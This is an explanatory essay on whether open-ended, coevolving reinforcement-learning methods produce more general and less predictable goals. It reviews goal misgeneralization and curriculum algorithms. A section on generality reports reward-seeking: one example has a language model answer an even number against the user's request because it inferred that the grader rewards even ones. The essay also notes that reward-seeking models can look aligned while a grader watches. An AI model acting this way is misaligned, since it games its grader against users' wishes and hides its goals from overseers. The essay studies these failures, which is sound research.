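# Does open-ended, coevolving training produce more general and less predictable goals?

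## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment. The designers write a rule that turns what happens into a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The method has produced programs that beat people at strategy games, and AI companies now apply it to large language models. Some designers choose a set of tasks before training, while others let the tasks or the opponents change as the agent improves. The dispute is over whether these changes make the agent able to do more, and whether anyone can predict what it will pursue after training.

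A simulated mouse in a maze illustrates the difficulty. It moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which sits in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. After enough practice, the mouse heads straight there. It may have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and both goals lead to the same behavior when the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is moved, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will still run there instead of following the cheese.

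This maze is a test from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). It resembles one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In that maze, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the mouse ignored the cheese once it was elsewhere.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which training adjusts. A level is one concrete version of the environment, such as a maze with particular walls, a starting square and a position for the cheese. The return is the total reward over an attempt, with later reward counting for slightly less. In the mouse example, the true goal is "go to the cheese", which the designer intends and, in the simplest case, rewards. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earns nearly the same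 reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal can score worse than pursuing the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing levels, but not quite all, since the cheese may lie on the mouse's path to the corner.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal, as the corner-running mouse does. If the mouse blundered into walls whenever the layout changed, that would be a capability failure. If the designers had rewarded the corner by mistake, the reward would be at fault, but here the reward is correct and the mouse is still skilled. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can reach much worse outcomes than one that merely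 has accidents.

The proxy can persist because the cheese is rarely outside the corner in training. If it is elsewhere in one training maze out of 10,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 of average return, since no return can exceed 1, and ordinary training may never close that gap.

### What counts as a goal

Talk of goals in a neural network sounds like talk of desires. The definition that researchers use in these experiments is behavioural: an agent's goal is the reward function it acts as if it pursues, in situations where the candidate goals come apart. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Record the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. For each candidate goal $R$, work out how probable that path would be for something pursuing $R$, weight the result by how plausible $R$ was to begin with, $\eta(R)$, and add up:

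$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

The next step is a similar sum over "devices", meaning fixed rules of action with no assumed goal. If the agent sum is larger while the reward is low, the policy is pursuing a goal the designer did not intend, and Bayes' rule ranks the candidate goals. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting square moved.

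The calculations quickly become intractable outside tiny worlds. A test that requires less computation is to offer the agent a choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes it had never encountered. For each pairing, they counted which object the agent reached first over 100 attempts. If an agent's choices come from anything like a goal, a single score per object ought to predict them. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the rest, compared with about half for guessing. The training didn't require the choices to be consistent in this way, so the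 result is decent evidence that "goal" is a fair word for what these agents have, at least in a world made of coloured shapes.

The definition does not always pick out one goal, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the top-left of a maze may be heading for that corner or for any spot where two long walls meet, and only a maze that puts these in different places would show which. Langosco and colleagues found this problem in the video game CoinRun, where the part of the agent that picks actions tracked a different proxy from the part that estimates future reward. They also concede that their framework does not naturally fit systems of several agents, a problem for this question, which is partly about opponents.

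Behaviour is also a poor guide to mechanism. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a language model that are partly stable across environments and causally influence how the model generalises. Two models could behave the same on every test anyone had run and still differ in those features. Neither this usage nor the behavioural one implies felt desires. The behavioural one also leaves open whether the agent plans, searches or just acts on reflex.

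### Four ways to train the mouse

In the simplest case, the designers make a fixed set of levels, say 200 mazes, and the mouse practises on those. According to Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained this way easily overfit to the levels they see, and they stop learning once they have mastered them.

Domain randomization draws fresh mazes at random from a fixed distribution, so the mouse can no longer memorise its way through. But the distribution stays the same whatever the mouse learns. If the cheese is in the corner in 9,999 of 10,000 mazes, it will keep appearing there at that rate. Jiang objects that somebody has to choose the distribution more or less arbitrarily, and that random draws may hit instructive levels less often as the space of possible levels grows. The term "fixed benchmark" covers both a fixed set and a fixed distribution,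 because the designers choose each before training and neither changes in response to the agent.

Unsupervised environment design leaves the choice of levels to an algorithm, which keeps selecting or building them to suit the current agent. Many versions look for high regret, the gap between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets there. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. Then the expected regret is

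$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A search for levels with a low return could select a maze whose walls seal off the cheese. Every mouse gets zero return there, so there is nothing to learn from it. Regret is also zero in that maze, so a regret-seeking algorithm doesn't select it. A solvable maze with the cheese at the far end has high regret for the corner-runner and none for a perfect cheese-finder. Training against a regret-seeking algorithm aims to minimize the agent's worst expected regret over all levels, which is called minimax expected regret.

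Finally, the maze may contain another learner, such as a cat that earns reward for catching the mouse. Each dodge the mouse learns changes which tactics earn the cat reward, and the cat's next tactic changes which dodges work for the mouse. Language models also increasingly train among other agents. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed large training runs in Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate freely, because it is hard to understand how behaviour changes over such runs.

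In coevolving training, the agent and its tasks or opponents each change in response to the other. The term covers both the level-choosing algorithm and the cat. Open-ended learning is a stronger term because it requires new, learnable tasks to keep appearing without a set end point. A cat and mouse that keep repeating the same few tactics forever are coevolving, but their learning is not open-ended.

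Fixed and open-ended training differ in several ways at once. When training moves from 200 mazes to a maze with a cat, the mouse sees more mazes and different ones, perhaps including many more distinguishing levels. The mazes may arrive in an order that depends on the mouse's progress. What counts as good play keeps changing because the cat keeps changing. The mouse's return now depends on another agent's behaviour as well as on the maze, and the whole run may use more computing power. If the mouse trained with a cat turned out to follow the cheese anywhere, any of these differences could be the reason.

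Changing the training objectives over time may itself matter. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the common assumption that training on a series of objectives amounts to training on their weighted average. It suggests that the outcome probably depends on how easily the agent can tell the phases of training apart and how much skill carries over between them. The agent might develop one disposition that works everywhere, separate specialists for different phases, or habits that each new phase partly overwrites. This is conjecture, but it gives a reason to doubt that "more variety" is a single quantity.

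Better-controlled experiments change fewer things at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the same type of network, learning algorithm and underlying distribution of mazes, and varied how training picked its levels. Their experiment compares random levels with adapted ones and does not include the cat. They also pointed out that several rival approaches, such as choosing levels for diversity or for learnability, had not been studied in connection with goal misgeneralization.

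### "General" and "predictable"

A mouse that can get through any maze has general ability. Whether it goes for the cheese in all of those mazes depends on its goal, and a true goal is general if the mouse still pursues it in new situations. A mouse that runs to the corner has the ability but not the goal of reaching the cheese. Its ability may even make this failure possible. Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to teach robust skills as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, since an agent without such skills performs badly when something changes.

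People also call a goal general when it applies everywhere. "Score well" applies to any task that has a score, including a programming exercise where "go to the cheese" would be useless. A language model's score comes from a grader, the process that scores its outputs in training or testing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one of their examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but apparently stray metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a late snapshot from a training run, infers this and answers 4. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family whose members differ in what exactly they pursue, for instance reward over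 the whole training episode or the return on an individual action. So the claim that open-ended training makes goals more general could be good or bad news, depending on what the speaker means by "general".

"Predictable" also needs a careful definition. A forecaster may know only the training pipeline, the whole sequence of training stages the agent will go through. Brown and Young try to predict what an agent will choose between from which objects earned reward at each stage, without examining the finished agent.

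But forecasting from the agent's behaviour in training can fail, as the mouse example shows. Ten thousand perfect runs to cheese in the corner are equally good evidence for both goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and more runs like these would not distinguish between them. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that an aligned language model and a reward-seeking one can look identical while a grader is watching.

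Another question is whether a second training run would end in the same goal if it used a different random seed, the starting number that fixes the random choices made in training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times from the same starting point on the same prompts in the same order. The model set its own reward, from 0 to 9, with 30 runs for each of two wordings of the rating question. The results included claims of human-like feelings, Party loyalism, hyphenated word salad, and a model that declared its own answer "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and the setup is unusual because a model that rates its own answers can reward its own early quirks. In the game experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the same wrong goal appeared consistently across seeds. Someone who had run that training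 before could therefore have predicted the goal, even though watching the agent on its training levels would not have revealed it.

There are two opposing expectations about how varied, adaptive training affects goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that variety exposes wrong goals, because an algorithm that searches for high regret will move the cheese, and an agent that runs to the corner will no longer be rewarded. *Physics of RL* (2026) draws the opposite hypothesis from a mathematical toy model. It suggests that variety favours goals nobody chose, because a habit such as reasoning about the score can be rewarded on every task, while narrower habits are rewarded only on their own tasks.

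Both could be true in the same training run. An agent that runs to the corner loses reward once the cheese is somewhere else, so a search for high-regret levels can expose that goal. But a model capable enough to work out what the grader rewards could aim at the score without losing reward on any graded level, and the search would then not expose its goal.

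## How training generates its own tasks and opponents

A search for high-regret levels can expose a wrong goal only if it can generate a level where that goal fails and its scoring selects that level. The main algorithms differ in which levels they can generate and how they score them. In all of them, the agent's result on one task helps decide which task comes next. This idea is older than today's neural-network agents, and one of its best-known early uses did not involve mazes or games.

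### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. One step might compare the 3rd and 7th numbers in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The network works if it sorts every list of a given length, and networks with fewer steps are better. For lists of 16 numbers, the best design known in 1962 took 65 steps. By 1969 a researcher named Green had found one with 60.

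In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to breed short sorting networks by simulated evolution. The program held 65,536 candidate networks and scored each one by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. It discarded the worse half and bred the rest, splicing pairs of networks together and adding occasional random changes. Hillis started every candidate with the 32 steps that open most of the best known designs, but the best result still took 65 steps. After a few generations, nearly every surviving network could sort most of the test lists, so the tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones. The population also settled on a few imperfect designs that had to get worse before they could improve.

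Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, matched with one network. The network scored points for the lists it sorted and the parasite for those the network got wrong, and both populations bred from their high scorers. When many networks shared a flaw, lists that triggered it multiplied, and networks without the flaw became more common. The best network now took 61 steps, one more than Green's.

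Hillis reports that runs with parasites (evolving tests) were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best network from each set-up, not the spread across runs. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but describes only the results with evolved tests in detail. We therefore can't tell from the published results how much of the benefit came from tests responding to the networks and how much came from the tests merely varying.

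Rewarding a parasite for every failure it causes is safe here because every list can be sorted, so a parasite cannot pose an impossible test. A maze-builder with the same reward could raise its score by making the goal unreachable.

### Self-play

In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself. Training starts with the rules of a game and a policy that may play at random. The policy plays both sides, the rules determine who won, and the training algorithm makes the winning side's actions more likely. The updated policy then plays an updated copy. Many versions also store old copies and sometimes bring them back as opponents, so that the agent can still beat earlier tactics. If the two sides have different jobs, as with the cat and the mouse or in simulated hide-and-seek, two policies train together and each adapts as the other changes.

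Self-play matches the difficulty to the learner, because its opponent is a copy of about the same strength, but the board and the rules stay the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task such as Go will produce a system that can also write poetry or do philosophy. They conclude that the environment has to change as well, as it does in their algorithm, and eventually the reward function too.

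### POET

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course: stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs, and ground roughness. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses small amounts for tilting its body and using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

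The algorithm keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of one course and one agent that practises on it. The list begins with flat ground and an untrained agent. Training then repeats three operations:

1. **Make new courses.** At intervals, POET copies courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200 and changes their numbers at random. A new course starts with its parent's agent. POET drops the course if that agent scores below 50 or above 300, since it is then too hard or too easy. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from the five most similar ones it has already admitted, past or present, and favours the unusual ones. When the list is full, the oldest courses leave.
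2. **Train each agent on its own course.** The optimizer tries 512 small random variations of the agent's network and moves the network towards the variations that scored better.
3. **Try transfers.** At intervals, POET tests every agent on every other agent's course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

What comes out is a collection of courses, each with a specialist that can walk it.

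Wang and colleagues then tested whether POET's process was necessary. They took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents directly on each one with the same optimizer. They made five attempts per course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a giant staircase and 19.2 on a mixed course, all far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because trying to cross it risked the 100-point penalty for falling.

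Direct training is a weak baseline, so Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a conventional curriculum. The curriculum started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards a target course, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. Agents trained this way often solved the easiest class of POET's courses but failed on the two harder classes. The curriculum got as many training steps as POET had used along the target course's line of ancestors. That count leaves out POET's other branches, although POET had to run them to find out which ones would help. Each full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

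Both comparisons also have a selection effect, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so it could not fail on them. POET might never have reached a hard course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. The experiments are good evidence that the route mattered for these courses, but they are not a fair comparison of the methods on courses that neither had seen.

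The test of transfers does not have this problem, since it compares POET with and without them. In three normal runs, roughly half of about 19,000 transfer attempts per run ended with an agent from another course replacing the current one. Three further runs with transfers switched off produced and solved no courses in the hardest class. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which works well enough there. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, kept stumbling, and eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The shuffling agent, given the same amount of training, reached 309 and never stood up.

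POET was presented as a step towards open-ended learning, but its search space is limited because gaps and stumps have maximum sizes and the walker's body does not change. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a successor, says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

### Regret as the measure of a useful level

The limits of 50 and 300 make sense only for this walker and this reward, so someone would have to find different limits for a maze. Regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's actual return, can be used across environments.

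Suppose the mouse could train on one of three mazes. It has nearly mastered maze A. In maze B the cheese is so far away that even a perfect mouse gets only 0.5, because later reward counts for less. In maze C, walls seal off the cheese.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes the mouse's return picks C, where the mouse learns nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret picks B, where the mouse has the most to gain. Domain randomization picks all three equally often.

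An adversary that minimizes return can make the task impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and raised the adversary's permitted strength over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, an adversary that minimized return drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while one that maximized regret left the task possible.

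Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds on every level where success is possible. The first assumption is that every return counts clearly as a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread within either. The second is that some single policy succeeds on all those levels. The proof concerns the ideal policy, which training may not find.

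### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues replace it with the performance of another learner. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The adversary builds levels, and the protagonist and antagonist both attempt them. The protagonist is the agent the designers want to train. In the maze version, the adversary places the start, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.

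Both agents try the finished maze several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}}=\max_i U(\tau^A_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U(\tau^P_i)$$

Here $U(\tau^A_i)$ and $U(\tau^P_i)$ are the antagonist's and protagonist's returns on attempt $i$, and $n$ is the protagonist's number of attempts. The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can reduce regret on a given maze only by raising its own return there. PAIRED keeps only the three updated networks and does not store the mazes.

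If a maze is impossible, both agents score zero, and so does the adversary. The adversary scores well when the antagonist solves a maze that the protagonist fails, and best when the antagonist solves it quickly. This pushes the adversary towards the easiest maze the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the adversary has to build a slightly harder one.

In tests on two hand-made mazes the agents had never seen, PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40% of trials on one and 18% on the other. An agent trained against a return-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and one trained by domain randomization never reached it. These figures come from ten trials for each of five training runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

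Comparing the protagonist with the antagonist gives only a rough estimate of regret. On maze B the true regret is 0.4, but if the antagonist also gets only 0.1, PAIRED's estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building the maze. The estimate can also be high when there is little to learn. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that PAIRED in a car-racing game often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, which therefore outscored the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the other two acting together can improve their results by changing strategy, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They also acknowledge that several networks trained against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

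### Prioritized level replay: choosing instead of building

Learning to build good mazes is hard because the adversary places dozens of blocks but receives only a single score at the end, which gives it little information about which blocks helped. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) avoids this problem by generating levels at random and choosing which ones the agent should see again.

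At the start of each attempt, the algorithm either draws a new level or replays an old one. The agent plays and trains on the level, and the algorithm records a score for it and when the agent last played it. The score comes from the agent's value network, which predicts how much reward is still to come, and is high when those predictions are badly wrong in either direction. The reasoning is that an agent at the edge of its ability sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its predictions are often wrong. On a level far beyond its ability, the agent always fails and correctly predicts failure, so the score stays low.

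The chance of replaying stored level $i$ is

$$P(i)=(1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}$$

where the level with the highest score has rank 1, $c$ is the number of attempts so far and $C_i$ is the attempt on which the agent last played the level. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the choice favours top-ranked levels. With three stored levels and $\beta=1$, the ranking part gives them chances of about 55%, 27% and 18%. The other part, weighted by $\rho$, favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores date from an earlier and different policy. The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games, and the scheme is still in use: *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies it to choose among stored levels.

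The method originally had no worst-case guarantee. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by replacing the original score, which does not measure regret, with an estimate of regret, and by training the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new random level, but only so that the algorithm can score it.

The theory explains why discarding data from random levels can help. Suppose a share $p$ of training uses high-regret levels and the rest uses random ones, with returns between $B^-$ and $B^+$. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret may exceed the lowest achievable value by up to $2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half of training is random, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the agent trains only on high-regret levels, the bound is zero. In maze and car-racing tests, agents trained this way also did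 better on human-designed courses.

### Estimating regret from the agent's own record

Without an antagonist, an algorithm has to estimate regret from what the agent has done. Jiang and colleagues use two estimates. Positive value loss resembles the original replay score but counts only the stretches where things went better than the value network predicted:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big)$$

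Here $T$ is the length of the attempt and $\delta_k$ is the prediction error at step $k$, which is the reward received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. The discount $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly later errors lose weight. If an attempt earns more reward than predicted, the agent can evidently do better than it usually does.

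Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the value network's prediction $V(s_t)$, averaged over the attempt:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big)$$

In a simple case, the estimate uses only the prediction at the start. On maze A, the mouse has once scored a perfect 1.0 and the prediction is 0.9, so the estimate is 0.1, which is correct. On maze B, the prediction is 0.1. If the mouse has ever found the best route, the estimate is 0.4, which is also correct. But if its best attempt so far earned 0.15, the estimate is 0.05, and the algorithm wrongly ranks A above B. The estimate fails on levels where the agent has never yet done well, which are the sort that a search for high regret should find.

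Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly by success rate from never solved to always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent stood to learn, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it still prioritized levels the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value predictions, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

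They also gave one algorithm an unfair advantage by letting it see only solvable levels and rank them by failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task, and it performed very well. When the same algorithm could pick from all levels, it chose impossible ones, as in the maze C example, and did badly. The theory therefore seems sound, and the weak point is the regret estimates.

Their remedy is to drop regret and score each level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that level. This "learnability" score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when it always succeeds or always fails. It beat the regret-based methods in four test environments. Measuring $p$ takes extra attempts on each level, and the score applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails.

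Learnability gives a score of zero to levels where an agent always fails because it pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese at the far end of the maze. Its success rate there is zero, so the level scores the same as an impossible one, even though the mouse's true regret is high.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different estimate of regret, because positive value loss measures how much better than expected an attempt goes, while attempts at hard levels usually go worse. The new estimate compares the highest value predicted during an attempt with the reward the agent went on to earn. If the mouse reached a junction from which the value network predicted 0.4, then wandered off and got nothing, the estimated regret is about 0.4. Value networks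 can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. As a result, the method again misses some hard levels that are solvable but that the agent has not yet solved.

*PACE* (2026) scores levels without estimating the best return. After an attempt on a level, it makes a trial update to the policy, measures how far the network's parameters move, and discards the update. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one earlier method gets better estimates of the best return by training a separate policy to solve every level it scores, so it can score fewer levels with a fixed computing budget.

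### ACCEL: editing levels that worked

If random generation produces a useful maze only once in a million draws, replay can reuse that maze but can't make it appear sooner. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that combines replay with POET's method of modifying environments that already work.

ACCEL starts from very simple levels, such as empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL uses positive value loss to estimate the level's regret. If the estimate is high enough, the edited level joins the store and may later be edited again. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that a small change to a useful maze tends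 to produce another useful maze.

For the corner-running mouse, the choice of edits matters as much as the score. If an ordinary training maze starts with the cheese in the corner, an editor that can move the cheese can turn it into a distinguishing level in one step, but an editor that can only move walls never will.

ACCEL's agent reached the goal 53% of the time on mazes much larger than any in training, compared with 25% for prioritized level replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues also ran ACCEL on POET's walker, where it produced and solved courses about as difficult as POET's using less than 0.5% of the simulation steps. They attribute this to ACCEL's search for high regret, since it has no bonus for novelty and no hand-set score limits.

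ACCEL trains one generalist agent, while each POET agent has to master only its own course. The generalist solved 12% of newly generated courses from the hardest class, compared with 1% for an agent trained with replay alone. It had low success rates on six courses modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved, although agents from nine of ten training runs solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 tries. *TRACED* (2025) describes a later method that adds a measure of novelty to regret and another that generates levels with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators.

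### Who writes the reward

Although the tasks and opponents adapt, people still write the rule that defines success. Hillis's parasites change which lists a network has to sort, but the definition of "sorted" is fixed. Similarly, a stronger Go opponent changes which moves win but not what counts as a win. POET can generate a staircase that no one specified, and the walker still earns reward for moving forward. The adversary in PAIRED has its own reward, but Dennis and colleagues chose the formula for it.

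In the methods below, coevolution changes the situations an agent meets but not its stated objective. The framework doesn't require this. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that the adjustable part of a level can include its reward function, and Wang and colleagues call new reward functions a natural extension of POET. Some systems do change the reward, as in Zhong's experiment with a language model that rated its own answers.

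| Method | What changes during training | What people fix beforehand | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's parasites | Test lists, bred for the errors they cause | List length, compare-and-swap steps, the meaning of "sorted" | A short sorting network |
| Self-play | The opponent | The game's rules and the definition of a win | One policy, or one for each role |
| POET | Obstacle courses and the agents assigned to them | The walker's body, types and maximum sizes of obstacles, score limits, reward rule | Many courses, each with a specialist |
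| PAIRED | Levels, the adversary that builds them, and the antagonist | The parts a level can contain, reward rule | One generalist |
| Prioritized level replay | Which stored levels the agent replays, and how often | The random level generator, reward rule | One generalist |
| ACCEL | Stored levels, through repeated edits | Starting levels, permitted edits, reward rule | One generalist |

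## Whether richer environments produce broader ability

Researchers usually test breadth by scoring a trained agent on held-out levels, which it never saw in training. An agent that has only memorised its training levels will fail on new ones. A good score is therefore evidence of skill, though how strong that evidence is depends on how much the new levels differ from the old ones.

Finding out why an agent passes is harder, because richer training usually changes the number and kind of levels, how training picks them, the opponents and the computing power all at once. A few experiments change only one of these.

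### More levels of the same game

In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine agents on this game. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level at every attempt. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so the agents with more levels got less practice on each one. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times. These are the average results for the deeper of their two networks:

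| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels nearly mastered them but still failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training levels and new ones almost disappears. Every agent in the table had the same network, learning algorithm and amount of practice, so the improvement must come from the number of levels. Training picked levels at random and involved no opponents. This is some of the clearest evidence on whether richer environments produce broader ability.

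Changing the network or the training method also helped. With the simpler network, agents solved 71% of new levels after training on 500 levels and 78% after training on 4,000. The deeper network reached 80% with just 500, so it helped more than an eightfold increase in levels. Cobbe and colleagues also got better results from 500 levels by blanking out random patches of the picture, or by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one. Random actions presumably help because they make a memorised sequence of moves useless.

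In a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered over platforms, an agent trained on 1,600 levels averaged only 10.4 points even on those same levels. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 16.0 on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large random set contains a natural curriculum, because easy levels teach skills that carry over to hard ones.

The CoinRun effect might have been peculiar to that game, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on new levels caught up with their training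 scores. The experiment extends the CoinRun finding to other games, but because each agent learned only one game, it doesn't show that practice at one game helps with another.

In a further test, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the levels of each Procgen game in a fixed order. Each agent started every attempt at the first level, moved on when it succeeded, and went back to the start when it failed. The agents became competent over the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. Their training scores rose steadily, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

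### More kinds of task

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 2,000 papers on training environments, separates the environment, which fixes the possible situations, actions and rules, from the task, which adds a reward and a starting point. One maze can be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. Training can add variety to either part. CoinRun's generator varies only the environment, so a thousand levels with different layouts all share the same objective.

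*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds built at DeepMind, with ramps, platforms and loose objects. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and up to two other players. The game gives each player a goal made from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, or being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. A player earns one point for each timestep in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 points in a two-minute attempt. The agent receives a description of its own goal but not of the other players' goals, and it can't see its score.

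The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven different co-players. Nobody knows the best possible score on most of these tasks, so the researchers divided the agent's score by the best that a mixture of reference agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112% of that reference, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%. It earned some reward on 95% of the tasks. The researchers inspected the remaining 5% and found that they were impossible for people too. Many required the agent to make another player hold an object, which can't be done unless that player cooperates.

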